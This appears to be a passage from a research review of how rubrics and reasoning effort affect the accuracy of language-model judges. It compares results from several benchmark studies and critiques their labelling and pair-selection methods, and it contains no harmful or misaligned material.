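Each experiment in this section runs only part of the four-condition test of the verifiability explanation. Jayarao and colleagues run three of the four conditions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* varies the rubric and an effort setting in combination, but no person graded the answers. Three other studies give the judge criteria in every condition, so they can show whether reasoning helps under a rubric but not whether it helps because of the rubric.

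### A rubric or a thinking mode

In their RewardBench experiment, Jayarao and colleagues also gave the Qwen3 judges a rubric with thinking turned off. The table shows how many points of accuracy the rubric and thinking each added, compared with the same judge using neither.

| RewardBench category | 1.7B, rubric | 1.7B, thinking | 4B, rubric | 4B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | −2.4 | +21.1 | +1.5 | +19.0 |
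| Chat Hard | +3.1 | +13.5 | +8.8 | +18.7 |
| Safety | +12.9 | +0.1 | +11.2 | +3.5 |
| Chat | +0.8 | +6.6 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

In mathematics and code, thinking raised accuracy by about 20 points, while the rubric added almost nothing. A rubric written for a whole set of coding questions cannot contain the solution to any one of them, so the judge still has to work out which answer is right. When Jayarao and colleagues showed the larger judge an answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a rubric, the judge's accuracy in this category rose by 8.6 points.

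The pattern reverses on safety. The rubrics give the judge a refusal policy that it otherwise lacks. They describe what a good refusal contains and when refusing a harmless request is a fault. Even a small judge can apply a written policy, though there is a lower limit on size. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 47.8% on safety without the rubric and 44.0% with it.

Part of the safety gain may come from rubrics that hint at the correct choice. Jayarao and colleagues prepared a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and some safety subsets contain only requests that a model should refuse, or only requests that it should answer. A rubric tailored to such a subset can come close to stating which response should win.

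The comparison does not include a thinking judge with a rubric. Each model has only one thinking score, apparently from the plain prompt, so the results don't show whether the gains from thinking and from the rubric add up, overlap or reinforce each other. The larger judge had little room left to improve on safety, since it reached 95.3% with the rubric alone.

### A written rationale before each verdict

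In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately judges decide whether a response to an instruction meets a single criterion, such as a limit on the number of items. The criteria come from existing instruction-following benchmarks, including InFoBench, and people wrote or checked all of them. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1, judged with and without being asked for a rationale, and with either one criterion per call or the whole list at once. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses met and its accuracy on criteria that they missed, so guessing scores 50%.

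| | Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | Qwen2.5-32B, rationale first | GPT-4.1, verdict only | GPT-4.1, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | 69.0 | 77.4 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Whole list in one call | 61.0 | 69.9 | 63.4 | 70.4 |

A rationale added 8.4 and 6.7 points when the judges took one criterion at a time, and 9.0 and 7.0 points when they took the whole list. The similar gains suggest that a rationale doesn't work mainly by stopping the judge from skipping items on a long list, since it would then have helped much more with whole lists. GPT-4.1 still did five points better judging single criteria without a rationale than judging the whole list with one.

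The gain varied widely by type of instruction. For GPT-4.1 on single criteria, it was 12.9 points for instructions that set several requirements at once, but about 2.5 points for instructions with conditional steps and for those with a standing system prompt.

These gains are large, but Pan and colleagues' labelling method favours the conditions that did best. Four models first judged all the criteria in each list together, and Pan and colleagues dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then judged each remaining criterion separately, with a rationale, and a unanimous verdict became the label. Where they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the rationales and decided. Pan and colleagues also dropped any criterion on which those two differed. The labels are therefore the conclusions strong models reach when they judge criteria one by one and explain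 their verdicts. A judge that works the same way may match the labels more often even where the labels are wrong. Human annotators checked 160 labels and agreed with 85.0%, so some of a seven-point gain could come from resembling the labelling process rather than from judging better.

The selection also makes the gains look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues kept 3,486 of the 20,685 criteria they had collected, mostly by removing those that no model disputed. If a rationale made no difference on the removed criteria, a gain of eight points on the remaining sixth would be little more than one point overall.

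Pan and colleagues also break accuracy down by type of criterion for four judges, all of which wrote a rationale. OpenAI trained two of them, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, to think before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and the version of Qwen3-235B used here, have no thinking mode.

| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of items | 61.3 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
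| Limits on quantity | 68.7 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| Content to include | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 |
| General quality | 72.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| Role or persona | 72.0 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| Style and tone | 79.0 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 87.0 |

The o3-mini results match what the verifiability explanation predicts. It beat both non-thinking models by 9 to 28 points on order and quantity, which a judge can check by counting, and beat neither on style and tone. The gpt-oss-120b results fit less well, because that model also led by about eight points on style and tone. It may be the better judge overall. The four models differ in other ways besides thinking. Also, a verdict on tone counts as accurate if it matches the verdicts of other language models, which may not match what readers would say.

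### Thinking about one quality at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides human labels for separate qualities. Each judge decides which of two answers to a question about an image is better on a single named quality. Three annotators from a pool of nine doctoral students compared each pair in the same way. Xiong and colleagues kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie.

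One part of the benchmark covers open-ended requests, such as captions and stories, with 1,000 labels for completeness, use of visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. The other part, which Xiong and colleagues call "verifiable reasoning", covers problems in mathematics, science, coding and visual puzzles, with 425 labels for qualities such as logic, exploration of alternatives and conciseness. They kept only pairs whose final answers were both correct or both wrong, so the judge compares the quality of the working and does not have to decide which answer is right.

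They tested two model families at two sizes. InternVL3.5 can run with thinking on or off, but Qwen3-VL comes in separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, which also differ in their training. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five criteria in each part.

| Judge | Open-ended, off → on | Change | Problem-solving, off → on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | +2.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 | +3.9 |
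| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | +6.5 | 56.9 → 70.7 | +13.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | −0.3 | 71.4 → 69.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | −0.6 | 71.4 → 73.9 | +2.5 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that thinking helps more with judging problem-solving than with judging open-ended text, with average gains of 4.6 and 1.9 points respectively. But most of both averages comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, whose two versions differ in more than thinking. In the cleaner comparison, between versions of the InternVL models, the smaller model gained more on problem-solving than on open-ended text, while the larger one lost more on problem-solving. The changes for the two larger judges are also small enough to be chance. The standard error is about 2.2 points for an accuracy near 70% measured on 425 labels, and about 1.5 points for one near 65% measured on 1,000.

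The judge's size predicts the gain better than the type of task does. Both 8-billion-parameter judges improved on both parts, while the two larger judges showed no clear improvement on either. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models already follow the criteria without thinking at length.

Noisy labels cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of task. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.718 on open-ended requests and 0.805 on problem-solving. If two annotators each choose the truly better answer with probability q, make independent errors and favour neither position, kappa equals (2q − 1)². Noisy labels then multiply a real improvement by 2q − 1, the square root of kappa, which is 0.85 for open-ended requests and 0.90 for problem-solving. A real gain of 4.6 points would therefore be measured as 3.9 points on open-ended requests and 4.1 on problem-solving, a much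 smaller difference than the one observed.

All of these judges, with or without a thinking mode, also had to write a detailed justification before the verdict. The table therefore shows the effect of adding a thinking mode to a written rationale, while Pan and colleagues found gains from asking for a rationale compared with no reasoning at all. A judge may get most of the benefit from the first few sentences of reasoning.

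Thinking had a stronger effect on whether the small judges kept the criteria apart. In many pairs, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Xiong and colleagues measured how often a judge also split its verdicts on such pairs. A judge that always chose the same answer on every criterion would score zero. On open-ended requests, thinking raised this rate from 34.5% to 66.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44.7% to 62.1% for InternVL3.5-8B, with little change for the larger models. A judge could also score well by splitting its verdicts at random, so they also measured how often it got both verdicts right. Thinking raised that rate from 18.4% to 37.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 25.0% to 32.3% for InternVL3.5-8B. Thinking therefore seems to weaken the halo effect in small judges, a benefit that has little to do with whether the criterion is checkable.

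How a model learned to reason also matters. Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had improved at tasks such as mathematics and chart reading through reinforcement learning. When judging problem-solving, these models recognised fewer conflicts between criteria than the original model did. This supports the rival explanation that training a model to reason on a narrow range of tasks limits where its reasoning helps.

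### Higher effort with the official answer in hand

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tests whether a judge with a rubric still needs to reason hard. Its rubric is everything an examining board publishes for a question, including the official answer and any criteria with marking levels. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times.

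Luna wrote better answers at higher effort, and its average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks. Raising a judge's effort changed the average mark it gave by at most 0.006. Marks for individual answers were also stable, changing by 0.019 on average when the two low-effort judges replaced the two high-effort ones. Luna did grade more consistently at higher effort. When it graded the same answer again, the standard deviation of its marks was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort.

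For twelve of the questions the experiment then removed parts of the rubric, which makes it the only one here to vary both the rubric and the reasoning. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers:

reliability = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(judges) + V(residual)),

where V is a variance and the residual covers everything left over, such as one judge being harsh on one particular answer.

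| What the judge sees besides the question and answer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and marking criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Nothing | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised marks by 0.074 on average, and the effort setting began to matter. Luna's marks then differed from those the judges had agreed on with the full rubric by 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This gap between the two effort settings is about twice as large as when the judge had the official answer.

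So the official answer made reasoning less useful, which was one of the possible outcomes of the full test. The rubric already contained what judges would otherwise have had to work out. The results for individual questions fit this explanation. Without the official answer, judges still separated good from bad answers to a mathematics question and one civics question, which they could solve on their own. On questions they could check only against the official answer, removing it shrank the spread of marks to about a third.

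The result is weak evidence about criteria for subjective work. Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the board publishes no official answer, so the finding that criteria are redundant comes from the other nine. On the essays, the judges gave all six writers marks within 0.04 of one another, whether the judges had a 26-level marking scale or nothing at all. Either the writers' essays were about equally good or the judges could not tell them apart, and only human graders could determine which.

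A low reliability figure can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily mean that judges disagree more. Reliability was 0.466 for a separate group of six questions, mostly essays, that had no published criteria, compared with 0.953 for questions marked on one criterion with at least three levels. Judges disagreed about equally in both groups, but marks varied much less between answers in the group without criteria, with a standard deviation of 0.043 compared with 0.221. The judges were fairly consistent about the essays because they gave nearly all of them the same mark. Putting these spreads into the formula, with a variation between judges of just under 0.05, gives both reliability figures.

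The experiment's lowest setting was low reasoning effort, so it cannot show how judges mark without reasoning. It also had no human marks, so it measures only agreement between models. The judges did give every empty answer zero and official answers an average of 99.0% of full marks, which shows that they can recognise answers at both extremes.

### Higher effort against human labels

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a much larger test of reasoning effort, this one with human labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gave 5,003 verdicts on nine sets of items. Two sets, drawn from university chemistry answers and HealthBench, have yes/no criteria. The other seven mostly use ordered levels and cover learners' essays, chatbot dialogue, assistants' replies and long answers to everyday questions.

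The judges ran first at their default effort and then again at high effort, where Luna used 1.8 times as many reasoning tokens and Gemini used three times as many. Over all nine sets, Luna's accuracy did not change, Gemini's rose by 0.5 points and DeepSeek's fell by 0.4. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 27 combinations of judge and set and fell in the other 15. After correction for the number of comparisons, only Gemini's gain of 2.5 points on the learners' essays remained significant.

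Checkable criteria gained no more than the others. On the chemistry answers, the changes were +1.5, +0.5 and −0.6 points. An answer meets one of those criteria if it contains a particular point, so the person who wrote the criteria had already supplied the knowledge of chemistry, much as the official answer does in the Taiwanese examinations.

More effort may not correct a judge that is stricter than the human raters. On the essays, people placed 36.3% of their ratings at the top two of five levels, but none of the three LLM judges placed more than 4.2% there. Nothing in the criteria showed the judges that their standard was stricter. Reading the whole rubric at once raised Luna's accuracy on the essays by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1, more than twice the largest gain from effort, and moved both judges' ratings closer to the human level. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed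 conventions missing from the written criteria, but they based this explanation on examining the errors afterwards and did not test it.

The default reasoning setting was medium for Luna and Gemini, and DeepSeek's default appears to have been close to high already. No LLM judge ran without reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more reasoning to an already substantial amount, but not the effect of that initial amount compared with none.

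### Judges that write no reasoning

The main purpose of the same study was to compare LLM judges with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. If written reasoning were essential for applying a rubric, these models should do clearly worse.

Jev was significantly more accurate than the LLM judges in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. Jev's leads were mostly on yes/no criteria, and it fell behind only on sets with ordered levels. On the chemistry answers, Jev reached 81.0%, compared with 76.1 to 79.2% for the LLM judges. The LLM judges cost at least 29 times as much to run.

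This is weaker evidence about reasoning than turning a thinking mode on and off, because the two kinds of judge differ in their training as well as their output. TypeSafe does not disclose Jev's training data, and the Decider's includes human ratings from HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks in the test. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) has a similar design but does not help here, because the LLM judge it was compared with had thinking disabled. Still, the results show that a judge can apply many criteria without writing down any steps and do about as well as current LLM judges.

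Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the judges made the same mistakes. They measured agreement on ordered levels with a version of kappa that penalises larger differences more heavily. On all seven sets with ordered levels, Jev and the three LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2's ratings of assistants' replies, agreement averaged 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and people. A rule that ignored the replies and always gave the same rating for a criterion was right 60.0% of the time on HelpSteer2, more often than Jev or any of the three LLM judges.

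The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident. On Jev's 84 most confident errors from the sets with ordered levels, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. At high reasoning effort the figure was 97.2%, so more reasoning did not help the judges avoid the errors of Jev, a model without reasoning.

Many of these "errors" may not be mistakes, because a judge can disagree with the average of a divided group without misreading the answer. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items that divided the raters. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous, so divided opinion is only part of the explanation. Shared training data, a general tendency to avoid top marks and the unwritten conventions could all contribute, and Rao and Callison-Burch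 say that their data cannot separate them.

### Results by type of criterion and kind of reasoning

Reasoning under a rubric adds as many as nine points in one of these studies and none in another. Much of this apparent conflict disappears when the results are sorted by what the judge must assess and by what the extra reasoning replaced.

| What the judge has to decide | Change in reasoning | Effect | Evidence |
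|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a response met a stated requirement | None → requested rationale | +6.7 to +9.0 points | Pan and colleagues |
| Which working is better | Rationale → thinking mode | Gains for small judges, unclear for large ones | Xiong and colleagues |
| Which open-ended answer is better on a named quality | Rationale → thinking mode | Smaller gains for small judges, none for large ones | Xiong and colleagues |
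| How many marks an answer earns, given the official answer | Low → high effort | Almost none | *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* |
| How many marks an answer earns, without the official answer | Low → high effort | Marks closer to those given with the full rubric | *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* |
| Whether an answer contains a specified point or behaviour | Default → high effort | −0.7 to +1.5 points | Rao and Callison-Burch |
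| Mostly, which level a quality reaches | Default → high effort | −0.5 to +0.7 points overall | Rao and Callison-Burch |

The clearest gains come from the study by Pan and colleagues, the only one whose judges started with no written reasoning. Every other judge that reasoned more was already writing an explanation or using some reasoning effort. The simplest explanation is that a little reasoning helps a judge apply a criterion and more adds little, especially for a strong judge. Pan and colleagues used older models and labels that reward a written rationale, so a current judge may gain less from starting to reason in writing than their figures suggest.

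Whether a rubric or more reasoning helps a judge more depends on what the judge lacks. Reasoning helped more in mathematics and code because the judge could work out the missing solution. On safety, the judge could not work out the missing policy, so the rubric helped more. Reasoning effort matters less when the judge is given an official answer, because it no longer has to find that answer itself. None of these cases requires a rubric to make a matter of taste checkable.

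The studies also disagree about whether a judge should take one criterion at a time. The two judges that Pan and colleagues tested gained 7 to 12 points when they judged each criterion in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges did slightly better overall when they read the whole rubric at once, but there was no clear difference once the essays were excluded. In Xiong and colleagues' study, GPT-4o lost 4.7 points on open-ended requests and 6.6 on problem-solving when it judged all the criteria together, while GPT-5 gained about two points on each. The judges that lost the most on long lists, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, have no thinking mode. Thinking may help a judge keep the criteria on a long list separate, though o4-mini, which does think, still lost 5.2 points on problem-solving.

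Sorting cannot settle whether reasoning helps with criteria such as "the tone is warm". Zhang and colleagues observed that reasoning can harm a verdict by bringing in irrelevant considerations, and a rubric ought to prevent some of that by specifying what the judge should look at. Xiong and colleagues' larger judges had such a rubric, and reasoning still did not help them on open-ended work. But these judges were already writing justifications, and the results average expressiveness with factual accuracy, so a gain on one could cancel a loss on the other.

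The full test would not need to be large. Suppose reasoning gained the judge one point without a rubric and eight points with one, as in the earlier invented example. About 1,400 labelled comparisons, each judged in all four conditions, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those gains, even if the judge's errors in the four conditions were unrelated. Multi-Crit has 1,425 human labels for separate criteria, and *ProfBench* (2025) has 7,347 response-criterion pairs from chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. To use either for the full test, researchers would also need people's overall preferences between the same answers.

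## Comparisons with human preferences, with and without a rubric

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still choose the answer that people rejected, because the rubric leaves out something people care about or includes something they don't. A judge can also misapply a good rubric by misreading the answer or setting aside its own verdicts on the criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two problems by giving the same judges rubrics from different writers.

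### The same judges with different rubrics

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference benchmarks, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the criteria that both supported, usually four to six. Some criteria cover requirements the user never stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people.

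Seven judges chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
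| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Five of the seven judges improved their agreement with human preferences by less than five points when they wrote their own rubric instead of using none. Replacing the self-written rubric with a human one added 22 to 28 points. Noisy labels can't explain the low scores without a rubric, because judges using human rubrics matched the labels 85% of the time, which would not be possible if the labels were very noisy.

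A smaller experiment varied both the rubric and the evaluator. On 100 of the pairs, human annotators were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time with the same rubrics. Changing the rubric changed accuracy by about 30 points, while changing the evaluator changed it by 7 to 9, which could partly be chance with so few pairs. The annotators had to follow the rubric they were given, so their 61% shows how much a poor rubric can reduce a careful reader's accuracy.

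The gap between human rubrics and the judge's own was smallest on instruction following, where users had spelled out what they wanted. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, accuracy was higher with human rubrics than with self-written ones by 11 points on instruction following, 28 on chat and 66 on safety. Its accuracy on safety with its own rubrics was 25%, far below chance, because a rubric that lists the requested details gives a higher score to the response that complies when it should have refused.

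### What the self-written rubrics missed

One user asked for "generic java code" that would convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, another kind of database, and "handle all the cases". No short program can do that. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model's rubric treated full coverage as achievable and required particular software libraries and a design pattern that the user had not mentioned.

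One of the two answers gave a partial converter and misleadingly presented it as complete. The other explained that full coverage was unrealistic and offered code for a limited set of queries. The second answer won under the human rubric but lost under the model's rubric, which failed it for being incomplete. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that had assumed 3%.

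In both cases the judge could easily have checked the missing criterion, but it was hard to realise that it belonged in the rubric. To see how common such omissions are, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared rubrics from five rubric-writing methods with the human rubrics. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The matching was strict, so an unmatched criterion may still be reasonable.

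Sampling more rubrics from the models did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

### Correct criteria and wrong verdicts

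Judges with human rubrics still chose wrongly on at least 15% of pairs. In one example, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a computer game. The judge recognised that one answer supplied only a fragment, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another, the rubric required a screenplay and a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that both answers failed on the quarterback and picked the one that met four of the five criteria, although people preferred the other. In a third, both answers to a question about hydration met every criterion, so the judge used a consideration of its own to choose between them.

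The SQL request appears here too, with two different answers. One attempted the conversion, but its code would not compile. The other had only comments where the conversion should have been, and the judge chose it because it compiled.

The trouble in these four cases lies mostly in how the judge combined its verdicts on the criteria, although Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe all four as failures to execute the rubric. The judge identified the game code as incomplete but gave this too little weight. In the hydration case, no criterion in the rubric could separate the answers. Thinking longer about each criterion would not have fixed either problem. Marking some criteria as essential might have fixed the first, and adding a criterion might have fixed the second. The cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often judges misweigh criteria or misread answers.

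### How the choice of pairs affects the gap

RubricBench keeps a pair of answers only if it meets at least one of three conditions: the instruction combines several requirements, some of which may be unstated; the rejected answer looks better on the surface (at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted, or more confident in tone); or the reasoning in an answer contains flaws that aren't apparent from its conclusion. This selection explains how GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 could score below chance without a rubric.

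Building a benchmark from misleading pairs can greatly inflate the apparent value of a rubric. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge is right 80% of the time when the better answer also looks better, and 45% of the time when it looks worse. If the better answer looks better in 70% of ordinary pairs, the judge scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 45 = 69.5%. On a benchmark made up only of misleading pairs, it scores 45%. A rubric that raised its accuracy to 80% on every pair would add 35 percentage points on the benchmark but 10.5 in ordinary use. Selecting pairs for unstated requirements also favours human rubrics over self-written ones, because people seem to be better at noticing such requirements.

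Results on less selective benchmarks suggest that the effect is real. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Its average accuracy was 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with one it had written itself. Nobody has written rubrics by hand for these benchmarks, so the gap between self-written and human-written rubrics on ordinary pairs is unknown.

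Scores without a rubric also vary between studies. On the same 1,147 pairs, with a nearly identical prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in the original study and 56.1% when Sun and colleagues tested it. They also found no consistent benefit from self-written rubrics. Five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. Small gains from self-written rubrics on this benchmark are therefore unreliable, but the much larger gain from human rubrics is reliable.

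Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges are limited by the quality of the rubric, not by their capacity to reason. The comparison of rubric sources supports the claim about rubric quality, but testing the claim about reasoning requires varying how much the model reasons, which their experiment does not do. Drawing 32 rubrics repeats one short process 32 times, so if the model tends to overlook whether a request is feasible, most of the 32 rubrics will omit it. A model that thought for longer before writing a single rubric might notice. The results for Gemini-3-Pro and other recent models make it seem less likely that longer thinking would be enough, but nobody ran the same model at several effort settings.

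The paper describes the condition without a rubric as a direct verdict, but the prompt in its appendix asks the judge to compare the answers and give its reasoning first. GPT-5.1 was near chance on these pairs even when asked for its reasoning, and it reached 82.9% with human criteria. This fits the verifiability explanation. But no judge applied the human criteria without writing a justification, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reasoning helps when the rubric is good.

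### Rubrics built from sample answers and past preferences

Other methods give the rubric writer more information instead of more attempts. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, show the writer eight sample answers to the same prompt. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, the method treats it as too broad and has the model split it into narrower ones. It discards criteria that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's or that repeat existing criteria, and it stops after 15 rejections.

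The reasoning behind this is a bound on the chance that the combined verdict is wrong. In simplified form,

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)),

where w holds the weights of the criteria, μ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and Σ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. Dropping a criterion that favours worse answers makes the numerator larger. Giving less weight to criteria that err together makes the denominator smaller. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, the method weights the first two at about 0.75 each and the third at 1.

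The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o as judge on JudgeBench and on PPE, a collection of 10,200 human preferences from a public chatbot site.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered results by about 12 points on both. Some of that drop may come from ties, because two answers that satisfy the same generic criteria get the same score.

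The large gain on JudgeBench depends heavily on which models wrote the sample answers. Accuracy was 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. The pairs were GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions, most of which have a right answer. Samples from a stronger model can put that answer in the rubric, much as GPT-4o's checklist in RocketEval contained the correct date. The 6.6-point gain on PPE is better evidence about ordinary preferences. When Sun and colleagues rebuilt the method for RubricBench, it scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for GPT-OSS-120B's self-written rubrics. Because they were reproducing a competing method without its original code, this result is weaker evidence than a test by the method's inventors would be.

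In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) also spend more computation on writing the rubric and use sample answers to guide it. Their method drafts five rubrics. For each criterion, it subtracts the share of a weaker model's answers that pass from the share of a stronger model's answers that pass, and it keeps the draft with the highest average difference. It then generates answers meant to satisfy the rubric, has a separate reviewer look for faults, and turns overlooked faults into new criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues report that scores from these rubrics agreed 9% more closely with scores from expert rubrics than the best rival method's scores did, and that self-critique or combining drafts alone brought only limited gains. So extra computation can improve a rubric when it produces new evidence about how answers succeed and fail. The method assumes that whatever stronger models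 do more often is better, which could turn a mere habit of theirs into a criterion.

Sun and colleagues come closest to matching the human rubrics on RubricBench. With the same judge, their system scores 82.8% and the human rubrics score 83.1%. The system is trained on about 36,600 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. A model proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, and the system collects about 1,000 of these criteria in a shared bank. A small network learns which criteria suit which prompts and how much weight to give each. Training then concentrates on pairs that the system still gets wrong or barely gets right. For a new prompt, the system selects six criteria before the judge sees any answer.

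The result shows that nobody has to write a rubric by hand for every prompt. But the system learned what people want from tens of thousands of human choices, so the result doesn't show that a model can work this out by itself. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with the test data, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same labelling habits.

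Some details suggest that the system succeeds differently from the human rubrics. A single criterion per prompt gave 81.5%, nearly the full system's score, while six equally weighted criteria gave 64.3%. Fewer than one in a thousand of the selected criteria were specific to code or science, although such tasks make up almost half the benchmark. The system may have learned general preferences, such as avoiding unrequested material, that work especially well on pairs where the rejected answer is often longer. On the three less selective benchmarks, the system raised the judge's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

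The learned and human rubrics also led to different verdicts on 26.8% of pairs. Both were wrong on 42 pairs, not many more than the 33 expected if their errors were independent. In one disagreement, a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text. In another, the human rubric rewarded a long email for completeness when the user had wanted a short reply. Sun and colleagues attribute 19 of the 42 shared failures to the limits of the judge, 18 to differences of taste that no criterion could settle, and 5 to probable labelling errors.

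### Where checklists helped and where they did not

Furuhashi tested whether checklists are worth using on every answer. GPT-4o wrote the checklists using six methods. Eight judges, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, then used them on two datasets. The judges wrote a rationale before their verdict when they had no checklist, and answered each item before giving an overall verdict when they had one. In a third condition, a judge used the checklist only if its ten verdicts without one were inconsistent.

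This selective use significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method when the judges compared pairs of answers from LLMBar. Six of the eight judges did worst there with no checklist. On InFoBench, where judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, selective use did not significantly improve results in any combination. The two datasets also differ in their human labels. LLMBar's labels mostly depend on whether an answer followed the instruction, and its annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. InFoBench's overall scores come from raters who agreed much less, so judges using a checklist had a less consistent standard to match.

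No method of writing checklists was best throughout, but GPT-4o did best on both datasets when the checklist writer had been told to consider possible answers. One item written this way, for a calculus problem, was whether the response simplified the derivative to 4x + 5, so the rubric again contained part of the solution.

To find unhelpful items, the study removed checklist items one at a time and measured whether the smallest judge's scores moved closer to people's. In checklists that had made agreement worse, removing an item improved agreement about 40% of the time. Yet on manual review, more than 85% of a sample of these items were usable, and 77% of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written.

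Furuhashi suspects that inconsistent human scores are the cause, which is plausible for InFoBench. But the judge in this analysis had only 7 billion parameters and may have misapplied good items. Most of the effects were also small, so chance variation between runs could have made many harmless items look unhelpful. A low correlation with overall ratings is therefore a poor reason to delete a criterion without first checking whether the judge applies it correctly.

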